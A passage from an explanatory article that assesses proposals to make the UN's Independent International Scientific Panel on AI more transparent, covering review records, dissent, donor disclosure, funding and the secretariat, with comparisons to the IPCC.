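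Verbatim records with names would therefore be a mistake. But Tucker and colleagues ask for less, and the panel could meet most of their aims by publishing arguments without saying who made them. The IPCC releases the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies after each report, so readers can see which objections the authors rejected and why. The panel would need outside reviewers before it could do the same.

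#### Visible disagreement

Under the panel's current procedure, each member reads the whole report at the end and approves or rejects it, and the report records any member who disagrees. This is too coarse for scientific disputes, because a member who accepts 58 pages and doubts one paragraph on page 59 will probably sign. The absence of recorded dissent in July therefore shows only that nobody objected strongly enough to refuse the report.

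The panel's report would be more informative if members could object to individual findings and if it used fixed terms for the strength of evidence. But companies that dislike a finding would quote the dissent, and fixed terms would require forty people to agree on how strong the evidence is for each finding, as well as on its wording. The terms would also need explaining, since experiments with the IPCC's vocabulary have found that many readers take "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intends. The panel could start by applying both changes to the ten or so findings in its executive summary that matter most to governments.

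#### Interests and donors

These bodies could publish what each donor gave, and on what terms, in an afternoon unless a contract forbids it. If a contract does forbid it, readers should know that too. Members' declarations of interest need more care because they contain personal information.

A standing committee on conflicts of interest would have more drawbacks. If panel members filled it, they would be judging people they have to work with every week. The IPCC's committee includes legal experts from the two UN organisations that sponsor the IPCC, and the AI panel could similarly ask two or three outsiders to serve. Some good candidates might decline to join a panel that examined their finances, but with about 65 applicants for each place, losing a few would do little harm.

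#### Pooled money and a separate secretariat

In a common fund, no donor can attach its money to a particular brief, which limits donors' influence, but the panel can still depend on a large donor. If Germany supplied half the fund, the panel would have to worry about losing that money. Some donors also want their name on a particular meeting or report and may give less without it. The IPCC has relied on a pooled trust fund for decades, and when the United States cut its contribution in 2017, other governments had to pay more.

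Funding the panel from the UN's regular budget would spread the cost over all 193 members, including the two that voted against the panel's appointment. It would also tie the panel to a budget that is already short and let governments bargain over its funding every year. A pooled fund with more donors, a cap on each donor's share and no money from AI developers looks like the better choice for now.

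Tucker and colleagues also want a "clear firewall" between the science and the secretariat. One model is the IPCC, where small technical units work directly for the scientists who lead each report, while a central office handles meetings and money. Individual governments usually host and pay for these units, so the units come to depend on them, much as the International AI Safety Report depends on Britain. Moving the whole secretariat before the report due in May 2027 would also disrupt the work. The panel could get much of the benefit by extending its rule for the three drafting staff to everyone who works on the text, including the rapporteurs.

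### What has the panel adopted since July?

Since the critics wrote, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has started numbering its briefs and has confirmed that the UN does not review or approve its findings. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published rules of procedure, members' declarations of interest, the amounts its donors gave or a procedure for corrections. In October, Tucker and two of the same colleagues still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their four main objections.

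The panel's members are unpaid and have been busy with other work. They wrote two briefs in five months and are preparing a full report for 2027. But publishing a method and a corrections page requires neither a General Assembly vote nor new money. The panel could publish both before the Dialogue in May, which would give governments four months to see how they work before deciding on the panel's future.
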